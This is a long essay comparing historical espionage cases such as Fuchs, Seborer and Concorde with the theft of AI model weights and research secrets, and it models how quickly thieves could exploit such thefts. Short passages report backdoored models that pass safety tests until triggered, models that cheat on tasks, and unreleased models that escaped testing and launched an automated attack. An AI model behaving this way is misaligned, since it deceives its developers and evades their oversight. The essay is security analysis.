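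The KGB knew about Venona, the American codebreaking project, decades before the public did. William Weisband, a Soviet agent, joined the codebreaking unit in 1945. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also spied for the Soviet Union, regularly received Venona translations in Washington from autumn 1949. By late September, Philby knew that investigators suspected Fuchs. In October, Moscow began warning American agents who had dealt with Fuchs, which gave them several months to prepare before his arrest.

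### Oscar Seborer

Oscar Seborer, an American soldier trained in electrical engineering, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and was present at the first atomic test. In July 1951 he left the United States with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother, and the four defected to the Soviet bloc in 1952. At the time, no security agency suspected any of them of spying.

The FBI learned about Seborer through Jack Childs, an informant inside the American Communist Party. In November 1954 Childs travelled to Toronto with Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who worked for the party. After Needleman met a Canadian Communist official in private, Childs heard the official ask how to spell "Seborer". Childs spent the next year drawing out the story. In November 1955 Needleman wrote that Oscar had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper.

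The FBI could not investigate openly without making Needleman suspect Childs, so it used a worried relative's letter to the State Department as a pretext for a few interviews. Childs and his brother Morris continued to supply intelligence on the Communist leadership until 1980, so protecting them may have mattered more than investigating a man already out of reach.

The FBI released the relevant pages in 2011 among tens of thousands of others. Klehr and Haynes matched them to notes from KGB files that described a Los Alamos spy code-named Godsend, and published the result in September 2019. The FBI had learned of Seborer's spying after about ten years, but the public did not learn of it for more than seventy. Historians had until then linked the Soviet Union's quick development of the bomb to three spies in the project, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in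 U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

Identifying Seborer did not reveal what he stole. Needleman's remark about a formula suggests that it was important, but according to a 1947 KGB message, Seborer's group had "hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes think he may have passed information to Soviet military intelligence earlier, which would explain why the two sources differ. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

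Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, but only Soviet documents published in the 1990s showed that the hydrogen bomb papers he passed on included the idea of compression by radiation.

### The spies who stole Concorde and Mirage plans

France and Britain discovered the Concorde thefts in several ways. British and American intelligence warned the French about Pavlov. Decoded messages from Moscow led to Fabiew's arrest in 1977, fifteen years after he began working with Soviet military intelligence. James Doyle, a former British Aircraft Corporation employee, came forward himself. He was apparently the electronics engineer whose claims appeared in newspapers in 1971. That October, the attorney general told Parliament that a prosecution would be unlikely to succeed on the evidence available (Hansard, 1971).

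Ace stayed hidden for much longer. The KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin spent years copying files, including Ace's. He approached the British embassy in Lithuania in March 1992 and left Russia that autumn. His notes unmasked hundreds of agents, according to Corera (2025), in *The spy who came in from the Co-op*. If Britain first learned of Ace from these notes, it did so about 25 years after the KGB recruited him and 14 years after the Tu-144 last carried airline passengers. Calder Walton named him publicly in 2023, 20 years after Concorde retired.

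Frauenknecht's theft became public much faster. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Swiss attorney general announced the charges three days after Frauenknecht's arrest in September 1969. Other people also had far more chances to notice his crates of documents than they would have had with a roll of film. Switzerland had no secret codebreaking to protect, so it could put him on trial.

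### The break-ins at American companies

The F-35 break-in of 2007 became public in April 2009, so officials took at most two years to discover it. They had learned that files were missing but had not publicly named any individual thief. In Seborer's case, American officials knew who the spy was but not what he had taken.

Su Bin's group operated for more than five years before his arrest in 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice says the hackers used techniques to avoid detection. If investigators had been watching the group before they arrested him, the thefts could have been discovered much less than five years after they began. The evidence investigators obtained was unusually detailed because the men had emailed one another lists of files, instructions and reports on what the material was worth.

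These two cases are not enough to show that victims notice computer theft faster than other theft. A computer break-in can leave records that photographing a document does not, but investigators still have to find them. Victims seem to have noticed thefts sooner since the Cold War, but this may also reflect which thefts are known.

### The thefts that nobody has found

The table includes only thefts that somebody eventually discovered. Thefts that remain secret would have the longest discovery lags, so the average understates how long victims take to notice.

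This bias is strongest for recent thefts. Suppose ten thefts happened in 2010, and the victims noticed two after 2 years, two after 6 and two after 14. They will notice another two after 25 years and never notice the last two. A historian in 2026 would know of six thefts, with an average lag of just over seven years. By 2035 the average would be almost twelve years, and two thefts would still be unknown. Recent spying can look easier to detect simply because the slow discoveries have not happened yet.

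The Soviet atomic spies show how much discovery can depend on luck. Only messages up to 1945 could be decrypted, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, but they referred to spies nobody had detected before. Without the printing mistake of 1942, Fuchs and Hall might have stayed hidden much longer. Seborer's code name did not appear in any of the decrypted telegrams.

Even good evidence can make investigators overconfident. In August 1950 AFSA reported that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the wartime atomic spy ring. AFSA listed Hall separately, as a scientist who had worked outside the ring, but did not know about Seborer. NSA ended the Venona project in 1980 with some code names still unidentified.

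Secrecy can also make it look as if victims noticed a theft later than they did. Before 2019 an outsider might have assumed that nobody had noticed Seborer's spying, though the FBI had known since 1955. Victims probably already know about some thefts that seem undiscovered.

The exploitation lags have a similar bias. A theft that leads to no product has no exploitation lag, and historians have little reason to study it. Most stolen documents probably led to no product. East German evaluators gave few stolen items their top rating, and nobody has traced a Soviet aircraft part to Ace's papers. The atomic bomb and Mirage cases are famous partly because the stolen plans were useful, so their lags of two and a half to four years are probably shorter than a typical thief would need.

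### What victims did once they knew

Discovering the spying helped most while it was still going on. In August 1943 the FBI received an anonymous letter that named eleven KGB officers in North America. One of them, Andrei Shevchenko, was collecting information from the Bell Aircraft Corporation. According to Benson and Warner, the FBI persuaded two of his agents to work for it and fed him harmless material during the last year of the war.

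Defections also reduced later losses. In late 1945 the Soviet courier Elizabeth Bentley went to the FBI, and the KGB recalled the officers she had exposed and shut down many of its American networks. Historians do not agree on how much longer the spying would otherwise have lasted. Sheila Kerr of Salford University told The Independent that without Venona the Soviet networks would have kept working for years. At Los Alamos, at least, the end of the war had already stopped much of the spying. By 1947 the KGB was complaining that Hall, Seborer and a third spy, David Greenglass, had changed jobs and lost their access.

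Some security measures restricted spies whom nobody had identified. After President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in 1947, the commander of a US Navy sonar laboratory tried to remove Seborer because he seemed a security risk. Seborer moved to another navy office, where he was the only person in his unit without a clearance, and resigned in June 1951. His brother Stuart persuaded the army to drop its own case in 1949 by denying any connection with communism. Such checks could restrict a spy or miss one, and they also cast suspicion on people who had stolen nothing.

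Arrests often came too late to protect the most important information. Fuchs had already stopped handing over information when investigators identified him. According to *What's the context?* (2020), a British government history article, his exposure still harmed cooperation between Britain and the United States, which was already strained by American reluctance to share nuclear knowledge. In France, Pavlov's expulsion in 1965 removed one organiser, but other agents went on stealing Concorde documents for years.

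A victim can also change the stolen design. This can defeat a jammer or missile built to exploit a particular weakness, but it does not help much against a copy, since the old drawings still describe something that works. The change may take many years, as the CIA expected for the Soviet equipment that Tolkachev had described.

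## What stolen weights give a thief that stolen drawings did not

The Soviet Union had the plan of a working atomic bomb by the end of 1945 and needed nearly four more years to build one. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model as soon as the copying ends, but can learn little from the weights about how it was made.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between stealing a model's weights and stealing algorithmic insights (also called algorithmic secrets), the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", because it can run or adapt the model without doing any research. The insights don't include a model, but a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can use them in every model it trains later.

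One example is a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it would not have gained a new chatbot, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

### Why the product does not contain its recipe

Suppose an estate agent fits a straight line to confidential sales records and finds that a flat's price, in thousands of pounds, is 3 times its floor area in square metres plus 20. The model's weights are 3 and 20. A thief who copies them can price an 80-square-metre flat at £260,000, exactly as the agent would. But the thief can't tell from the two numbers which sales the agent used, how she removed faulty records or what other formulas she tried, and so has learned little about making a better model.

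The weights of a large model reveal somewhat more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they can expose some of the innovations behind the model. Banerjee, in the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks they give away the architecture but not much else, with one important exception. If a company had trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief might extract trade secrets by questioning the model. A reader replied that companies probably leave such documents out of the training data.

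That may be true of public models, but it is less likely to be true of some internal ones. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that Google's engineers use an internal coding assistant trained on proprietary data. A thief who stole a model like that might also get some of the knowledge used to build it.

### What the thief no longer has to build

A thief who copies a model's weights has the main part of the system itself, so strictly this is not design theft. The closest precedent may be the unexploded Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers copied. They had the product but still had to learn how to manufacture more. Anyone with a model's weights can make another set by copying a file. The copy is exact, so with the same code and suitable chips it should perform like the original.

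The weights also contain the result of training, the most expensive step in building a model. In the Soviet bomb project, plutonium production largely set the date of the first test, and no spy could send enough plutonium for a bomb. Computing power plays a similar role in AI training, but a thief who takes the weights doesn't need to repeat the training. RAND's 2024 study of weight security cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for processing every thousand tokens, or word fragments. At those prices, a thief could process nearly 12 trillion words before spending as much as the training cost. Newer models have different costs, but no stolen aircraft drawing let a thief skip so much of the expense.

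Weights are also easier to check than drawings. Soviet specialists did long calculations and experiments before they trusted the bomb design from Fuchs. A thief can give a stolen model problems with known answers and find out within days whether it works.

The thief can then change the model. Banerjee points out that further training could remove its safety restrictions, so that it would help with mass surveillance or weapons development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely. A thief can misuse the model in this way without understanding how it was made.

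### The limits that computing power sets

A thief still needs chips to run the model, and the number of chips limits how many copies can work at once. Most writers on the subject have China in mind as the thief. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that China's top developers still rely mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia. American export controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to mass-produce its own chips.

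Analysts disagree about how much this would hold China back. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), China can devote enough chips to a few important projects to train competitive models, but its smaller total limits how many models it can train at once and how widely it can deploy them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. It judged that China had enough to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. If so, China could run a stolen model on a large scale, using chips it would otherwise have needed for training.

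The advantage would still go to whoever had more chips. Suppose the owner can run 200,000 copies of a model that does AI research. A thief with an eighth as much computing power could run 25,000 copies of the same model. They would speed up the thief's research, perhaps a great deal, but the owner would still have eight times as many.

Unfamiliar chips add some engineering work, but it is manageable. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its models in a compact number format that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip does not directly support. DeepSeek has run its models on that chip by converting them to another format. The article estimates that matching one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips takes roughly three to five Huawei chips, depending on the model and number format.

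A thief also needs to know how to run the model well. Large models need software that divides the work efficiently among many chips, and models that carry out long tasks need programs that connect them to tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count these methods as algorithmic insights because they can make a model cheaper to run and improve its results. A thief who took only the weights might get worse results than the owner until the thief's engineers had built comparable software. An experienced AI company could probably build it much faster than a government that had never run a large model.

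### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets needed protection years before weights did. He was concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expected developers to discover the methods needed for AGI before they trained it, so a thief could take the methods before any AGI weights existed.

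Aschenbrenner thought those methods would be extremely valuable. Better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3.2 each year, and the leading American companies had stopped publishing their advances. He estimated that if they kept their secrets, their advantage could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. At the rate he gives, that is two to four years of improvements.

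Secrets are also much easier to carry away than weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, compares stealing one kilobyte of important insights a month with stealing two terabytes of weights. Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but the two figures differ by a factor of about two billion. Dean estimated that about a thousand employees at a leading company had broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

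The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that rivals would stay years behind unless they stole the secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Aschenbrenner had expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fall further behind, but *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of his forecasts, judged this clearly wrong by mid-2026. If rivals can rediscover a secret within months, stealing it saves them only those months. However, Epoch AI doubts that rediscovery can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, so secrets that save computing power would still be worth stealing.

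To show the value of secrecy, Aschenbrenner recalls that Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, and Germany turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German bomb project. That attributes a lot to one error in a project that had many other problems, but small pieces of information can redirect a programme. In 1943, spies' reports of the Chicago graphite reactor led Kurchatov to change the Soviet programme's priorities.

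Aschenbrenner expected weights to become more important. In 2024 he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China. But if China stole a model that could do AI research, he argued, it could automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". That conclusion doesn't follow from the theft alone, because the United States would be using the same model or a better one, probably on more chips. Aschenbrenner partly answers this by arguing that China might build larger data centres, but it would also need chips to fill them.

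### When Banerjee thinks weights are worth stealing

Banerjee finds several of a thief's possible motives weak. A thief could not make much money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the owner has more chips and lower costs. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they are worth that much if open models are only a couple of months behind. The gap may be somewhat wider. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as estimating that the United States led China by six to nine months.

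Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his example, OpenAI has an internal model that makes its research five times faster, and a thief uses a copy to get the same speedup. Stealing a model that has no such effect may not be worthwhile, partly because the owner would tighten security and the thief might not get a second chance.

Banerjee's example assumes that the thief gets the same fivefold gain as the owner. But the gain depends on the chips available for running the model and testing its ideas, so a thief with fewer chips would probably gain less. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, estimates that stealing an early research model would speed up China's research by nearly 50 percent, so that a year's work would take about eight months. The scenario assumes that China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for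 AI, and it describes a scramble to get a later stolen model running efficiently. These are forecasts, but they show how far below fivefold the thief's gain could be.

Banerjee notes that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. Having both would be worth more than having either alone, because the thief could use the stolen model immediately and use the secret methods to train its successor. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies take secrets for years before they take any weights. Russian spies also steal secrets, but Russia has little use for them because it has no major AI project.

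### The case for protecting unreleased models

Delaney and Acharya argue that a thief who waits for a model's release will always be behind, because the company will have something better by then. To reach the frontier, the thief has to steal internal models while they are new. They warn that China's energy supply and willingness to build could then "flip the global balance of technological power". Like Aschenbrenner's argument, theirs is weakest where it infers computing power from electricity, because a country with plenty of electricity still needs chips.

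The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, adds that China could use stolen models for military purposes and hacking. It also argues that Chinese developers could get round the chip controls by using a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones. Each copy would need fewer chips, though a smaller model may lose some of the original's ability. Both articles call for the American government to help companies with security.

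Strict security could also slow the research it protects, and extreme measures could destroy the advantage they were meant to preserve. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage contrasts AI research, which depends on conversation and access, with keeping a decades-old nuclear weapon system running. The problem is greater for secrets, which many researchers need to discuss, than for weights, which few people need to copy.

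### Lessons from the atomic spies

At least one essay on AI governance has drawn lessons from Soviet atomic spying. It argues that spies can most easily pass on simple, abstract ideas, such as the basic bomb designs. It therefore expects spying on AI companies to matter most if progress depends on a few such ideas, and less if progress comes mainly from training larger models with known methods.

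That conclusion holds for ideas but not for weights. If progress depends mainly on computing power, a finished model becomes more valuable to steal, because someone else has already done the computation. The atomic spies had nothing comparable to steal, which may be why the lesson from their history doesn't cover this case.

The essay is more persuasive about materials. The United States and Britain tried to control the world's uranium supply, but stolen information about plutonium helped the Soviet Union make a bomb from the uranium it could get. The essay suggests that restrictions on AI hardware and on information might similarly reinforce each other. Algorithmic secrets reduce the computing power needed for training, so chip controls are less effective if those secrets leak. Stolen weights weaken chip controls even more, because the thief needs chips only to run the model.

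The essay also casts doubt on whether spies can easily transfer research taste, the practised judgement of which problems are worth pursuing. Stolen weights would not directly supply that judgement either, unless the model was good at choosing research problems. None of the stolen aircraft could help design its successor, so the cases don't show how much such a model would help.

### Which precedents fit

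Writers on AI have drawn only some of the parallels with earlier thefts in the table. The others are inferences from the history and need more caution.

| Parallel | Precedent | Who draws it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing AGI weights is like getting exact duplicates of finished weapons | American atomic bombs | Aschenbrenner |
| Perhaps 0.5 percent of staff with access to secrets are leaking them | Spies in the Manhattan Project | Dean |
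| Controls on hardware and information reinforce each other | Uranium and the plutonium route | The essay on atomic spying |
| A complete product specification is most useful to an experienced user | Mirage engine plans | Inference |
| A thief may lack one component that is very hard to make | Chinese fighter engines | Inference |
| An unfinished system may mislead the thief | The classical Super | Inference |

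Comparing stolen weights to duplicate bombs conveys how exact the copy would be, but omits the chips needed to run the model. A model needs a data centre for as long as anyone uses it, while a bomb needs only an aircraft to carry it. However, a country can use a model repeatedly, but a bomb only once.

Finished weights resemble the Mirage engine plans more than the early hydrogen bomb papers. The Mirage plans described an engine that already worked, and they went to a country whose mechanics knew it well. A Chinese company that already runs large models would be in a similar position. It would also avoid manufacturing, which Israel still had to do or have someone else do.

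Chips may play the same role in AI that engines played in Chinese fighters. China built airframes before it had the engines it wanted for them, and used Russian engines in the meantime. Its AI developers likewise use Nvidia's chips while Huawei improves its own. The United States could veto exports of Israel's Kfir because the aircraft had an American engine, and dependence on American chips gives the United States some influence over what a thief can do with stolen weights.

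The Super is a better precedent for an unfinished model. Companies save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a thief might take one from a run that the company later abandoned. Fuchs could not report in 1950 that the Super had failed, and a thief who had lost access to a company's network would likewise not hear about the model's faults. But the thief could run the model, so most of its faults would become apparent much sooner than the Super's did.

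Deliberate or subtle faults would be harder to find. Delaney and Acharya describe experiments in which researchers built models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. They also note that ordinary training has produced models that cheat on their tasks. If a thief used such a model to write research code or training data, the fault could spread to the thief's own models before anyone noticed.

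## Whether the historical delays apply to unreleased AI models

Soviet scientists tested an atomic bomb about four years after they received its design, and Israel took about two and a half years to go from stolen engine plans to a flying Nesher, if it used the plans. Stolen designs were usually still useful after such delays because most weapons stay in service for decades. A hacker sent Su Bin images of the F-22's missile launcher in 2010, and the F-22 is still flying in 2026. The Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb was one exception, as it was obsolete about two years after its first test.

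AI models become outdated much faster than weapon and aircraft designs. David Sacks estimates that China is only six to nine months behind the United States in AI, and companies often release their best internal models within months. But a thief with a suitable data centre could probably get answers from a stolen model within days and run it efficiently within weeks. The estimates for the thief are guesses, because a search of the news in early December 2026 found no report of anyone stealing the weights of an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

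### A worked example

Suppose an American company finishes an internal model on 1 January and a foreign rival copies the weights the same day. Without the theft, the rival would have built an equally good model by 1 October, so the company's lead is nine months. The rival has the stolen copy running well on 1 February, so the exploitation lag is one month. The company learns of the theft on 1 April, so the discovery lag is three months.

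The rival gets eight months' use of a model it would not otherwise have had. Discovering the theft in April doesn't shorten that period, because the company can't take the copy back. But if the company's next model is due on 1 May, the company has a month to protect that model. Investigators needed about seven years to identify Klaus Fuchs. If the theft took that long to discover and the company had a new model every four months, the rival could steal about twenty more.

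If the rival needed two and a half years to use the weights, as Israel may have needed for the Mirage engine plans, the stolen model would start working 21 months after the rival had built an equally good one, and the theft would gain it almost nothing. Stealing a model gives the thief early use of it only if the time needed to start using it is shorter than the owner's lead.

### Falling prices

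People who doubt that such thefts are worth much can point to how quickly a model's abilities become cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's research, which found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

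The price of achieving a given score falls fastest, by 66 percent a quarter, just after a model first reaches that score. In the worked example, answers that cost a dollar in January would cost between 4 and 15 cents by October. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that this makes open models less of a threat than they appear, because the newest models are smarter and also cheaper to run at any given level. The same argument applies to a stolen copy, because it doesn't change after the theft unless the thief improves it.

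However, these figures are what customers pay, and a thief pays only to run the model. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, so the early fall in price may exaggerate the fall in running costs. A low price in October also doesn't help a rival who wants to use the model in February. A model that can find unknown flaws in software may be most valuable in its first few weeks, before defenders have fixed those flaws.

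### Copying a model by questioning it

A rival may also be able to copy much of a model's ability without stealing the weights. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, described this practice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies got round regional restrictions by using resellers known as transfer stations, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

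The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They said it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but did not estimate how many months it saved. One of their examples suggests that distillation can start soon after a model is released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September the agencies were reporting that Moonshot AI had extracted a significant amount of data from it to train Kimi-K3.

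Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out in August 2025 or later. The agencies were also trying to persuade American companies to take countermeasures, so they had a reason to stress the harm.

If the agencies are broadly right, stealing the weights of a released model may not be worth the trouble. But distillation requires querying the model, which outsiders usually can't do before its release. One exception was Mythos Preview, which outsiders reportedly reached on the day it was announced, but there were only a handful of them, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A group that small would probably struggle to collect billions of tokens before the company cut it off.

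The value of stealing an unreleased model therefore depends partly on when the owner plans to release it. Suppose the company in the example releases its model on 1 April and the rival needs four months to train a rough equivalent on the model's answers. The rival would have that equivalent on 1 August, so stealing the weights would give it six months' advantage instead of eight. If the company never releases the model, the rival can't train on its answers and the advantage stays at eight months.

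The owner can also interfere with distillation. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which resembles Gus Weiss's plan to feed faulty technology to Soviet spies. A thief who has the weights runs the model privately, so the owner can't alter its answers.

### Models that speed up research

A model may still be worth stealing even if it will be obsolete within a year, because it can help the thief build its successor. The best public evidence that models already speed up research is a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, titled *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated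 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

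Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the estimate harder to check. Anthropic's reason for them also suggests that it thinks rivals could benefit from a description of its research, even without its models.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the worked example, the rival still has eight months of its own research to do when the stolen copy starts working. At 1.7 times the speed, that research takes 4.7 months, so the rival finishes its own equivalent 3.3 months early. The general formula is:

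time saved = (lead − exploitation lag) × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The table applies it to a nine-month lead.

| Speed-up | Source of the figure | Months saved with a 1-month lag | Months saved with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Low end of METR's range, from all causes | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | *AI 2027*, for an early research model | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Banerjee's example | 6.4 | 2.4 |

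The theft could save less time than the formula gives, because the rival probably already uses AI in its research. If its own models make that research 1.3 times as fast and the stolen model would make it 1.7 times as fast, the theft saves just under two months instead of 3.3. A shortage of chips would reduce the saving further. But the formula assumes that the rival builds its own model from scratch, and the rival could save more time by training the stolen one further.

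A rival gains more from theft as research speeds up, because each month contains more progress. If research runs at ten times its ordinary pace, a rival that saves three months gains what would ordinarily be thirty months of progress. But each month of the owner's lead also contains more progress. If the owner has more chips and a newer model, acceleration can widen the gap in ability even while the theft shortens it in months.

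### The theft in *AI 2027*

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes both effects. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, an internal model at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Dean, whose security forecast accompanies the scenario, estimates that China is about six months behind before the theft.

In the scenario, the Agent-2 file is about 2.5 terabytes, and thieves with an insider's credentials copy it in 25 pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours. The file should perhaps be larger, because Agent-2 has five trillion parameters at half precision, which normally takes two bytes per parameter, or 10 terabytes in all. Even at 10 terabytes, copying the file at the same speed would take only hours.

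OpenBrain responds by closing many of its fast connections to the outside, so that stealing its next model would take more than three months. Such limits have to be strict, because a thief can take Dean's two-terabyte file in two months at about 390 kilobytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections. Even an imperfect limit helps, because the model gets older during the transfer. In the worked example, a three-month transfer would cut the rival's use of the model from eight months to five. Transfer limits do much less to protect algorithmic secrets.

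In about a month, China gets Agent-2 running almost as efficiently as OpenBrain would. By August 2027 it is two months behind instead of six, but it has half as many chips as OpenBrain and never catches up. China's models speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, while OpenBrain's speed it up 25-fold. At those rates, two months bring as much algorithmic progress as roughly two to four ordinary years, so China may be further behind in ability than it was before the theft.

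The forecasters have revised their dates several times. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

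These revisions concern the pace of research, which affects how much a stolen model would be worth. Faster research would make the model more useful at first but also obsolete sooner. The revisions are not evidence that the theft will happen.

### Whether theft would end surprise

Stalin knew about the atomic bomb before Truman hinted at it, but he was slow to act on his spies' reports because he doubted them. A government that could test a stolen AI model would have less reason to doubt it.

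Such a government could learn something that even specialists had missed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump in ability at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. METR's team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial.

But foreign governments may not need spies to learn that a powerful model exists, because companies reveal a lot themselves. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while keeping it restricted, and any foreign government can read METR's assessment. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had an unreleased model more capable than its latest public one.

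A thief also learns little from a stolen model about the owner's plans for it or about its successor. Stalin likewise knew about the bomb but not when the Americans planned to use it. In *AI 2027*, China learns about Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4 through espionage, not from the stolen Agent-2 weights.

### Whether the owner would notice in time

In AI 2027, an AI system that monitors network traffic notices the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Dean expected the American government to learn of such a theft within a month, much faster than most of the historical thefts were discovered. That speed is plausible for a transfer of terabytes, but it depends on someone watching the right connection.

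Security was weak when Dean made the forecast. He judged that in December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic could probably protect their weights against professional hackers with about $10,000 to spend, but not against criminal syndicates or corrupt insiders. Security professionals polled at workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

Two incidents in 2026 also showed that developers could lose control of who accessed an unreleased model or what it did. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the press reported it about two weeks later. In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an automated attack. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. One of them was the unreleased model that OpenAI disclosed that month. In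 both cases the first public report came from someone other than the developer, though it is unclear how soon the developers knew privately. Neither incident was a theft of weights.

The lack of a publicly known theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. If someone stole a model in 2025 and the owner took as long to notice as investigators took to identify Fuchs, the owner would find out in about 2032. By then the model would be long obsolete, though its successors might still have benefited from it.

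The owner would have to notice the theft within weeks or months to limit the harm. It could then protect its next model and warn others about what the stolen one could do. If the stolen model was good at finding flaws in software, for example, an early warning would give defenders a chance to fix those flaws before the thief used them.
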